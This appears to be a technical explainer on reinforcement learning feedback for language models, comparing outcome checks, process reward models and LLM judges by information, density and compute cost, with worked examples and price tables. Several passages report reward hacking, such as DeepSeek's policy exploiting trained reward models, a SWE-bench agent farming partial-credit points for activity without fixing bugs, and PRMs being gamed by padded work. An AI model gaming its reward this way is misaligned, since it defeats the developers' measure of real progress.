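# Outcome rewards, process reward models and LLM judges: the cost and density of training feedback

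## The three kinds of feedback and what makes feedback dense

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it to improve how their models solve mathematics problems, write software and carry out long tasks with tools. When a problem has a known answer, a few lines of code can check the model's final answer at almost no cost, but this gives only one score for what may be many pages of work. To get more detailed scores, a developer can train a second model to grade every step (a process reward model, or PRM) or prompt a general language model to do the grading (an LLM judge). Both options cost more, whether in human labels, computing time or fees to the company that runs the judge, so developers have to decide when the added detail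 is worth the expense.

### From a score to an update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The model being trained is called the *policy*. It receives a *prompt*, such as a mathematics problem, and writes one complete attempt at it, called a *rollout*. The rollout gets a *reward*, which is a number. An *update* then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of high-reward rollouts more probable and those of low-reward rollouts less probable.

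*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses the field's standard notation, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and training maximises the expected sum of the rewards at all positions. With an *outcome reward*, every term in that sum except the last is zero. Step-level rewards assign a number to the final token of each *step*. A step might be a line of reasoning or, for a model that works with tools, one action such as a tool call.

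A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy prompt nearly every rollout earns it. Algorithms therefore work with the *advantage*, which is how much better an attempt did than some baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a separate value model to predict the baseline, and that model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with it. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

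A = (R − mean R) / std R

Here R is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If four of a prompt's five rollouts reach the right answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. If only one rollout had succeeded, it would have received +2 and the four failures −0.5 each, because the rarer result gets the larger advantage. Some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sign. If all five rollouts succeed or all five fail, they form a *uniform group*, in which every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

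The formula compares whole rollouts. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the update that shows what happens inside one. The update is a sum over every token in the group. Each token contributes the direction in parameter space that would make it more probable, multiplied by a number called the token's *credit*. When GRPO has only an outcome reward, every token's credit is the advantage of its rollout. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem and points out that if a rollout succeeds because of one good step in the middle, the update reinforces the preamble and filler as strongly as that step. Likewise, if a solution goes well until a late slip, its good steps take the same penalty as the bad one.

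This is a little less crude than it sounds, because pushes from different rollouts can cancel. If all five rollouts above opened with the same first line, that line would collect +0.5 four times and −2 once, for a total of zero. But the cancellation depends on shared text, and long rollouts share little. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for distributing credit, puts a typical rollout at about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents, meaning models that act over many turns in a software environment, routinely produce 100,000 tokens or more, so one number has to cover dozens of separate decisions.

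### One wrong step, scored three ways

Suppose the policy is asked to calculate a shop's profit. The shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens at $11 a box. Six pens are broken, and the shop sells the rest at $3 each, so the correct answer is $138. The policy writes the five steps below but miscalculates 12 × 11, which should be 132, in the fourth step. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Step | What the policy wrote | Outcome check | PRM trained on "are the steps so far correct?" | PRM trained on "how likely is a right answer from here?" | LLM judge asked about each step |
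|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 pens | – | 0.98 | 0.80 | correct |
| 2 | 96 − 6 = 90 pens to sell | – | 0.97 | 0.82 | correct |
| 3 | 90 × $3 = $270 in sales | – | 0.97 | 0.85 | correct |
| 4 | 12 × $11 = $121 in costs | – | 0.06 | 0.10 | wrong: 12 × 11 is 132 |
| 5 | $270 − $121 = $149 profit | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | subtraction fine, but it uses the wrong cost |

The outcome check compares 149 with 138 and returns 0, as it would for a page of nonsense. A PRM returns five numbers, and the drop at step 4 shows where the mistake is. The judge returns text, which the training code must turn into numbers, and the form of that text depends on the prompt. If asked for one grade out of ten, the judge might return 7 because the method is sound.

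Step 5 is awkward because it subtracts correctly from a wrong number. What a PRM should return there depends on what its labels mean. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, gave an early answer and was the first to compare process and outcome supervision for language models. It used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems on which Cobbe and colleagues had trained "verifiers" in 2021 to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues called such a model an outcome-supervised reward model and built a process-supervised one to compare with it. Part of their motive was that a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, which is of little use to a student and, in other settings, might hide a strategy that people would reject if they could follow it. Their annotators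 marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a false statement or a step that one would have to undo to get to the right answer. Every step before it counted as correct and every step from it onwards as incorrect, so step 5 would be labelled incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, and Lightman and colleagues later collected human step labels on a much larger scale.

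*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models find errors in mathematical reasoning. It requires only the earliest wrong step, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps is debatable. Steps are numbered from 0, and −1 means the solution has no errors, so the expected answer for the pen problem would be 3.

The two PRM columns measure different things. One shows whether each step is correct, and the other predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name "PRM" for a model that judges correctness and calls a model that predicts success a "value model". In practice the literature uses "PRM" for both, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes. The two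 scores can disagree. A line that restates the price of a box is correct but brings the solution no closer to completion. After the mistake in step 4, the predicted chance of success need not fall to zero, because the policy might recheck its multiplication and recover.

### Who gives the score, and how many scores there are

Scorers differ in two ways that are easy to confuse: what produces the score, and how many separate scores one rollout gets. "Outcome" and "process" refer only to the number of scores. The source can be a rule, a trained model or a prompted judge, and most combinations of source and number exist.

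The score for a finished rollout can come from an automatic check or a trained model. An automatic check needs something to check against, such as a reference answer or a set of tests for a piece of code. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a trained model that reads the prompt and the rollout and predicts whether the result is correct, so it can score problems when no answer is available. *DeepSeekMath* labels the two "Rule" and "Model", and trains the model on the rule's results. An ORM trained this way learns to imitate the check, but it can err where the check would not. For example, given the pen problem without its answer, an ORM might return 0.7 for a tidy solution that ends in $149. GRPO does not require an automatic check, although people now often mention the two together. The original GRPO experiments took their rewards from a trained model.

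In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models from human feedback, Lambert points out that researchers have used the term ORM in several senses, and that many ORMs output a probability at every token. In training such a model, developers copy the final verdict onto every token, so the target for all five steps of the pen solution would be 0, including the three that are right. Any difference between steps in an ORM's output is learned from many solutions with different endings, since nobody labelled the individual steps. In what follows, an ORM is a model whose job is to score the finished rollout.

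A judge can likewise grade only the end result. The 7 out of 10 above is finer than the check's 0, and perhaps fairer, but it is still one score, and GRPO would spread it evenly over every token. Judges can also grade individual parts of the work. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CriticSearch, a method in which a language model that receives no further training reviews a completed search session, with access to the reference answer, and grades each search action. *DRACO* (2026) starts from a rubric, a list of grading criteria whose verdicts refer to particular steps of an agent's work. In its worked example of a successful rollout, strong steps receive three times the credit of flagged ones, but the total credit is the same as under an even split.

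One source of feedback can also be used to train another. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge each step of some 860,000 sampled solutions, and then trained a PRM on its verdicts, so the judge supplied the labels and the PRM does the scoring afterwards. They also made forecasting labels for the same solutions by sampling completions from each step and counting how many came out right. A paper that mentions only "a PRM" therefore omits where the labels came from and whether they measure a step's correctness or the chance of reaching a right answer from it.

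The border between PRM and judge is itself thin. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, distinguish a discriminative PRM, which reads the partial solution and puts out a number directly, from a generative PRM, which first writes a critique of the step and then scores it. The score is often the model's relative confidence in the word "yes" as its verdict:

score = exp(q_yes) / (exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no))

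where q_yes and q_no are the raw values that the model computes for the two words before it turns them into probabilities. A prompted judge can work in just this way, and Liu and colleagues do count untrained judges among the generative PRMs. The line drawn here is training. A PRM has learned to score steps from examples, while a judge is a general model with instructions. (Implicit PRMs, which yield step scores after training on outcome labels alone, fall on the PRM side.)

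That leaves density. Feedback is *dense* when it gives different parts of one rollout different scores, and Singh and colleagues express the effect on training compactly. Where outcome-only GRPO gives every token the credit A, a dense reward adds a term that varies along the rollout:

credit = A + w

with w higher for steps that seem to raise the chance of success and lower for steps that seem to reduce it. A model that grades steps is not the only way to get there. PPO can start from a single outcome reward and still give different tokens different credit, because its value model revises its forecast as the text unfolds.

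In the pen problem, let w be the change in the forecast at each step, starting from 0.80 to match four successes in five. Step 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, steps 2 and 3 raise it by 0.02 and 0.03, and steps 4 and 5 lower it by 0.75 and 0.08. Adding these changes to the advantage of −2 gives credits of −2.00, −1.98, −1.97, −2.75 and −2.08. Step 4, the mistake, now gets the largest penalty, but the update still pushes the three sound steps down nearly as hard as it did without the dense term. Giving w more weight would widen the gap between step 4 and the rest, but leaving the sound steps roughly alone would require dropping A and training on w by itself.

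## How much the outcome reward already tells the model

For mathematics and code, the usual starting point is an automatic check that returns 1 or 0. How much the policy can learn from this reward depends mostly on how often it already succeeds.

### Information in a pass or a fail

Information theory measures an observation by how surprising it is. An event with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and an event that was bound to happen carries none. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a pass carries log₂(1/p) bits and a fail carries log₂(1/(1 − p)). Weighting the two by how often they occur gives the average information in one rollout's reward:

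H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The average information per rollout peaks at 1 bit, when p = 0.5. At a success rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail and each fail carries about 0.015 bits, so the average is only 0.08. The curve is symmetric, so a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time also yields an average of 0.08 bits.

GRPO loses more on top of that, because a uniform group produces no update. If the G rollouts for a prompt are independent, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Adding the two gives the chance of a uniform group:

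P(uniform) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Information per rollout | Uniform groups, G = 8 | Uniform groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 17% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups help, but each extra rollout takes as much compute to generate as the first. At p = 0.01, a group needs 69 rollouts to have an even chance of containing at least one pass.

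The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average success rate in it underestimates the share of uniform groups. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, its average is 0.5 but every group is uniform. Real training sets partly resemble this extreme case. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, trained the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, with eight rollouts per problem. Before training, the model scored 49% on a test set from the same collection, so the formula with p = 0.5 would predict almost no uniform groups. But at the start of the run, the most common answer was wrong in 49.1% of groups, and only 7.6% of all groups had a wrong most common answer but at least one correct rollout. That leaves about 42% of groups with no correct rollout. The share was still about 27% at the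 last checkpoint, and neither figure includes the groups in which all eight rollouts were correct, which are also uniform. Choosing prompts of medium difficulty reduces the number of uniform groups, so a fair test of dense feedback has to compare it with an outcome reward that also benefits from this selection.

### Few bits, but relevant ones

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text, and so learns a little from every token. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two kinds of training in bits per token in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

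Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, when the model has learned a good deal about language and can use the preceding text, it gets about 3 bits from each new token. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage in its parameters for every token it trained on.

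For reinforcement learning, he assumed rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, since the first DeepSeek-R1 model wrote about 12,000 on a hard competition problem. The outcome reward gives at most one bit per rollout, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed a million output tokens per attempt, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. By these estimates, pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token in the first case and three million times as much in the second. Both ratios assume a success rate near one half. At a 1% success rate, a policy that writes 12,000 tokens per rollout gets one bit about every 150,000 tokens.

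Ord presents his numbers as upper limits on what a model could learn, and a training method may fall well short of its limit. Partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. He also grants that some bits are more useful than others, and that much of the internet is text nobody needs a model to reproduce.

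A comparison that treats all bits alike may badly underrate reinforcement learning, at least on the task that the reward measures. Most of the information in pretraining text, such as which of two synonyms a stranger chose, has no bearing on whether a model can finish a proof, while a pass/fail reward concerns only that.

We can test both positions against published training figures. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model described in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using GRPO for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each. The correctness check supplied at most one bit for each of these 5.3 million rollouts, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, pretraining text supplies as much in 1.8 million tokens, or perhaps fifteen novels. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students,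 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody would expect pretraining on fifteen more novels to produce that gain. Ord's count is therefore sound, but it is a poor guide to how much a model improves on the task it is being trained for.

The reply also has a limit. The model could already solve some competition problems before the first update, as its 15.6% score shows, so the check had successes to reward. A model that had never learned to read could not have started learning from verdicts alone, however relevant each one was.

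Ord also guesses that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks they train on and adds little elsewhere. Results from Chen and colleagues partly support this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics alone, rewarding it for matching known answers. Its score on CRUX, a test of reasoning about short programs, rose from 27% to 54%. Its score rose only from 40.6% to 41.5% on a test of following instructions, and from 44.0% to 45.1% on a broad test of knowledge. Some of the gain on CRUX may come from the base model learning to set out its answers properly.

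Whether scoring every step fixes a shortage of bits depends on where the scorer's information comes from. A PRM computes its scores from text that the policy wrote, so anything it adds must come from its own training. Labels from people who read each step can contain facts that no outcome check revealed. A PRM trained on outcome checks can only pass on what those checks contained, though perhaps in a form that the policy can use more easily.

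### Recovering step rewards from the total

How much the outcome reward leaves out is partly a mathematical question. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two versions of the same data, a set of H-step rollouts produced by an earlier policy. One version includes the true reward for every step, and the other includes only the total. Researchers had generally expected learning from the totals alone to be far harder, because of a problem called coverage.

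Coverage describes how well old data represent what a new policy will do. One measure, C_traj, is the largest ratio of a rollout's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Another, C_sa, is the same ratio for a single action in a single situation, regardless of how the rollout got there. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options at each, and the choice never affects the next situation. The old policy picks either option with equal probability, while the new one always takes the first. The new policy's only rollout had probability 1/1,024 under the old one, so C_traj is 1,024. Each single choice had probability 1/2, so C_sa is 2. With a hundred steps, C_traj would be 2^100 and C_sa would still be 2.

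Learning from step rewards generally requires only that C_sa be small. With totals alone, C_traj had seemed to be the relevant number. Jia and colleagues prove otherwise. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose values add up, as nearly as possible, to the observed total for each rollout. They then use that function to predict how well any new policy would do, and show that the error is at most of the order of

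H^(3/2) × √(C_sa × log(|R|/δ) / N)

where N is the number of rollouts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The true reward has to be among the candidates. C_traj does not appear.

The result is surprising because errors on individual steps can cancel. A fitted function might overrate step 2 and underrate step 7 by the same amount, match every total in the data, and still be wrong about a new policy that takes only one of those steps. The proof relies on different rollouts passing through the same situation. If the fitted errors on the routes into that situation differed much, the errors in the totals would differ too, whatever happened afterwards, and the fit would be poor. A good fit to the totals therefore keeps the accumulated error similar across the routes into any situation the old policy often visited, and across the routes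 out of it. The new policy may spend more time in rarely visited situations, but at most C_sa times as much.

Language models satisfy this condition poorly. Because the state includes all the text so far, two solutions that both arrive at "90 pens to sell" in different words remain in different states. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C_sa essentially turns back into C_traj when the actions are tokens, in applying their results to a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Outcome rewards are then still no worse than step rewards in the theorem's sense, since guarantees for step rewards depend on the same coefficient. But that coefficient can grow exponentially with length, so neither guarantee is much help for training on long rollouts. A neural network may well treat paraphrases as the same situation, which would help, but the theorem does not cover this.

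The usual summary of the result, "up to polynomial factors in the horizon", also omits how large those factors can be. To keep the error fixed in this bound, the number of rollouts N has to grow with the cube of the horizon H, so ten times as many steps would require a thousand times as many rollouts. This is an upper limit, and the true requirement may be much lower.

The paper's other main result concerns what a process reward should measure when only outcome checks are available. For any policy μ, let V(s) be its chance of success from state s, and let Q(s, a) be its chance of success if it first takes action a there and then continues as usual. The advantage of that action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The proof uses a standard identity from reinforcement learning. If a different policy π acts and we add up μ's advantages along the way, the expected total equals π's success rate minus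 μ's. Since μ's success rate is constant, the policy with the highest expected total also succeeds most often.

The forecasts from the pen problem show why. They started at 0.80 and were 0.80, 0.82, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.02 after the five steps. The advantages are the changes from one forecast to the next. They add up to −0.78, the last forecast minus the first, so nothing the policy does in between can inflate the sum. If a developer instead rewarded the forecasts themselves, which are the Q values, the failed pen solution would receive a total of 2.59. A flawless two-step solution would receive at most 2.00, because each step can add no more than 1.00. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the best policy under Q rewards falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward.

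These results don't settle which kind of feedback a developer should pay for. The theorem on totals is about the number of rollouts in a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO generates new ones during training, a case the paper leaves to future work. The theorem also leaves out computation. Estimating an advantage usually means sampling continuations from each step and checking how they end. With eight continuations from each of the five steps in the pen solution, scoring that one solution would take 40 partial rollouts. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between the two signals in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from missing information. That seems plausible, but developers still have to run those algorithms, and a dense signal that saves GPU-hours is worth buying even if the outcomes contain the same information. The theorem also assumes that step rewards add up to the outcome,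 so it doesn't cover a developer who wants to penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### When nobody has the answers

Chen and colleagues measured how long an outcome check takes without reference answers. With known answers, each training step for Qwen2.5-7B took about 100 seconds and covered 128 problems. They then hid the answers and tried two replacements.

One replacement was Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A model with 32 billion parameters translates the problem and a proposed answer into a formal statement, a second model checks that the translation is faithful, and a third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. To save time, the system does this only for the most common answer among a problem's eight rollouts. It still added about 200 seconds to a training step that had taken 100. The other replacement was an LLM judge,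 Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which added about 80 seconds per step to check one answer per problem.

These times describe the worst case, in which all the answers are new to the system. The system stores each verdict, so Lean takes less time as the policy converges on answers that have already been checked. Storing verdicts would presumably save time with the judge as well.

The Lean pipeline was slower than the judge but more reliable. The answers it accepted were right 84.5% of the time, against 75.9% for the judge. Its mistakes came mostly from the translation into Lean, since the proof checker is sound. The judge accepted more of the correct answers, 96.1% against 88.0%. After training, the average score over nine benchmarks was 43.9% with Lean, the same as with known answers, and 41.6% with the judge. On two smaller models, the score with Lean was again within half a point of the score with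 known answers, and about 1 to 1.5 points above the score with the judge. The judge graded every rollout in these accuracy tests, but the 80 seconds covered only one answer per problem, so the judge was probably slower here than the timing suggests.

Lean confirmed the most common answer in only 53% of groups at the start of training and 71% by the end. Giving every rollout in the remaining groups a reward of zero would leave no differences in reward within each group. Chen and colleagues instead lower the reward for the unproved most common answer and favour whichever of the other answers has more support. This scored only 0.7 points higher than giving zero on Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.9 points higher on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When they rewarded the most common answer despite the failed proof, the larger model's average dropped to 34.2% and it solved no AIME problems. Missing rewards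 did little harm here compared with the serious damage from rewards that were often wrong. Filling the gaps in an outcome reward with a cheaper, noisier score carries the same risk.

### When almost every rollout fails

A check can also be free and accurate but nearly useless for training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects. The model worked in a sealed environment where it could read files, edit them and run commands. In the first run, the model got a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed at the end and 0 otherwise.

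That run collapsed within 30 training steps. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, dropped from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Over five more versions, Verma added safeguards against this collapse, changed how the loss averages over tokens, adjusted the learning rate and introduced partial credit. The last version ran stably until Verma stopped it at step 146, but it had not learned to fix any more bugs. Its average reward was 0.18, slightly below the 0.20 at step 16, and its best scores came from the same tasks as before.

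Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. Fixing a bug requires passing all of them, so the true success rate was lower still. Even at 5%, two-thirds of groups of eight would have the same reward for every rollout, and the share would be higher if the successes were concentrated on a few tasks. Checking the results took almost no computing time, but most of the computing time used for rollouts produced no update.

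Partial credit solved the problem of uniform groups. Verma gave points for the number of commands run, the length of the output and whether the model had produced a code change, among other things, so failed rollouts no longer all got the same score. The policy learned to run more commands and make more changes, but none of these repaired the software. Verma also combined the points into a single score for each rollout, so the finer reward was still not dense and gave no information about which of about ten turns had mattered.

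It is hard to say how much sparse reward contributed to the failure. Verma lists it first, but also cites the small set of tasks and the limits of a 14-billion-parameter model, and the six runs do not separate these causes. The book rightly claims only that this model, in this environment and with this reward, succeeded too rarely for learning to begin. It proposes on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model supplies a target for every token, but does not show that this would have rescued the project. A step-level scorer might also have helped if it could recognise progress on a repair. The points for activity were an attempt to reward such progress, but they failed because they measured activity instead.

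### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without process rewards

DeepSeek had the opposite experience, with a stronger model and tasks that it could sometimes solve. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards. One rule checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and another checked the output's format. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using trained outcome or process reward models. In large training runs, the policy learned to exploit them, raising its score without doing better work (*reward hacking*). Keeping them up to date also takes a lot of computing power and complicates training.

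The company had tried PRMs early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it dropped them partly because of reward hacking and the need for retraining, and partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Zheng and colleagues' survey also rates PRMs as more vulnerable to hacking than rewards tied to a known answer, particularly by policies that pad their work.

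Not all of these reasons apply equally in other settings. An agent's tool calls already divide its work into steps, so nobody has to define them, and the resources needed for retraining matter less if the alternative is a run in which most groups are uniform. Reward hacking is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek encountered it again when training the final R1 model to be helpful and harmless in general conversation, where it had no rules to apply and relied on trained reward models that scored finished responses. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer exposure led to hacking.

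## Counting the cost of a feedback signal

DeepSeek cited computing power as one reason for leaving trained reward models out of R1's reasoning training. A developer can estimate that cost before building anything, using a token count, a rule of thumb for the computation each token takes, and a few prices. A rough estimate is enough to tell the main options apart in the example below, where the most expensive way of scoring a batch of rollouts costs about 4,000 times as much as the cheapest one that uses a model.

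### Costs that come once and costs that recur

Some costs stay the same however many rollouts the scorer goes on to grade. For a PRM, these are the step labels and the computing time to train the model on them. A judge has almost no fixed cost beyond writing and testing its prompt. Running costs grow with every rollout. They include the tokens the scorer reads and writes, any extra text the policy has to generate, the memory the scorer occupies, the time other machines spend waiting for it, and fees if another company runs it. With F for the fixed cost and c for the running cost per rollout, scoring n rollouts costs

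total = F + c × n

Published figures for F vary widely. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training judge models, lists 100 GPU-hours each for two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter (7B) judge and 800 for a third. (A GPU-hour is one hour on one GPU, the type of chip that does nearly all of this work.) These totals give only an order of magnitude, because they come from different chips, one leaves out the time spent generating training text, and none is for a PRM.

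Retraining the scorer is a recurring cost. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike the scorer's training data, so the developer may have to label new rollouts and train the scorer again every few hundred updates for as long as the run lasts.

The memory a scorer needs is easy to overlook. A 7B model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a frozen scorer needs no gradients or optimizer data, so a developer can compress it, copy it or move it to separate machines. A scorer that keeps learning during the run needs both, which in a common setup brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. For a 7B model, that is 112 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte H100 (a widely used Nvidia GPU) can hold.

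A model can also need a lot of memory but little arithmetic. The open model GPT-oss-120B has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) ran it as a judge on a separate GPU, and training went from 8.8 hours on four GPUs to 11.7 hours on five. The paper reports a 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours, which determine the rent, rose by 66%.

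*SeekJudge* (2026), which compares judges for agents that operate a computer, calculates the cost of every self-hosted model from a public price per token. It avoids GPU time because that also depends on how well each system runs its requests in parallel, which has little to do with the judging method. Token prices are fairer for comparing methods, but a developer who rents GPUs also pays for them while they are idle, so a budget for a particular run should use GPU-hours.

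### Operations per token

A model with N parameters does about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes, because it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. Training on a token takes about 6N operations: 2N to process the token and 4N for a backward pass that works out how to change the parameters. In a model like GPT-oss-120B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

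Besta and colleagues' formulas also include a term for attention, the part of the model that uses the earlier text. This term grows with the length of that text. For a 7B model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a common design, attention adds about 7% to the 2N at 4,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, a normal length for an agent's rollout, it nearly triples the compute per token, so the 2N rule of thumb is no longer useful.

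For a 7B policy, generating each token takes 14 billion operations and training on it takes 42 billion. Outcome-only GRPO does both, for a total of 8N per token. (Some versions also run a frozen copy of the original policy over every rollout, which adds another 2N.) Having a 7B PRM read each token adds 2N, which is 25% more operations than the 8N total but increases the time by less than 25%.

### Why reading is faster than writing

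A GPU has to fetch a model's parameters from its memory before it can do any arithmetic with them. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 terabytes a second, so fetching the 14 gigabytes of parameters in a 7B model takes about 4 milliseconds. When the model reads a finished rollout of 4,000 tokens, a step called *prefill*, it processes all the tokens in parallel, so the GPU fetches the parameters only once. The arithmetic takes another 56 milliseconds at the chip's top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second.

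Writing the same rollout, or *decoding*, needs 4,000 fetches, because the model can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before. The fetches take about 17 seconds, so writing takes about 300 times as long, even though the number of operations is nearly the same.

Software narrows this gap by writing many rollouts at once, so that one fetch is enough to produce the next token of each. With 128 rollouts, the fetches still take 17 seconds in total, while reading all 128 would take about 7 seconds. The gap is wider in practice because the GPU also has to fetch stored results for the earlier tokens of every rollout, and because each fetch serves fewer rollouts as the short ones finish.

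A PRM that outputs only numbers has to process text but not generate it, and it can score all the steps in one pass because each score depends only on the text up to the end of that step. A PRM of this kind takes no more compute to run than an ORM of the same size. Besta and colleagues describe process reward models as having high overhead, which is true of those that generate critiques or search through alternatives. A judge that gives explanations also has to generate text, which is slower than processing it.

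### One update, priced six ways

Take a 7B policy that learns from 128 rollouts per update, each with 20 steps of 200 tokens. That makes 4,000 tokens per rollout and 512,000 per update. The following are assumptions:

- An H100 costs $3 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $2.95 for 28 November. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53, so the true figure could easily be a fifth higher.
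- The GPU reaches 40% of its top speed when it reads or trains, which for a 7B model means reading about 29,000 tokens a second or training on 9,500. It writes 10,000 tokens a second across a large batch.
- The problem statement and the judge's instructions have no length, and each call to a judge produces 200 tokens of output.

Without a scorer, generating the rollouts takes 51 GPU-seconds and training the policy on them takes 54, which together cost about 9 cents. Training therefore takes just over half the time. Singh and colleagues measured a share of 61% for outcome-only GRPO on a smaller model.

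In late 2026, using a large model as a judge costs 80 times as much per token as using a small one. At the start of December, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same prices OpenAI listed for GPT-6 Luna in September. The larger Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, as does GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list from November.

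| Signal | Tokens read per rollout | Tokens written per rollout | Added cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 0 | 0 | close to $0 |
| 7B PRM, one reading | 4,000 | 0 | $0.015 |
| Judge, one call per rollout | 4,000 | 200 | $0.06 small, $5.12 large |
| Judge, one call per step, no caching | 42,000 | 4,000 | $0.79 small, $63.49 large |
| Judge, one call per step, with caching | 4,000 new, 38,000 cached | 4,000 | $0.37 small, $26.57 large |
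| Monte Carlo, 4 continuations at 19 points | 0 | 152,000 | $1.62 |

The outcome check here only compares a number with a reference answer. A check that runs a software project's tests would need its own entry in the cost total.

A judge that grades each step separately has to see the steps before it. If a rollout has twenty steps of 200 tokens each, the first call sends 200 tokens, the second 400, and the twentieth all 4,000, for a total of 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000. For a rollout of m equal steps, the total is (m + 1)/2 times the rollout's length, so a judge grading 100 steps would receive the equivalent of about 50 full copies. Each call also includes any instructions, so a 500-token grading guide adds 10,000 tokens over twenty calls, compared with 500 for a single call.

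Caching removes most of this repetition. The provider stores its work on the text so far and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a token for five minutes. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on Haiku 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. A self-hosted judge can also use caching, and *SeekJudge*'s cost model counts only the new tokens at each turn. The table assumes that the calls for one rollout go out in order and that the provider will cache text this short.

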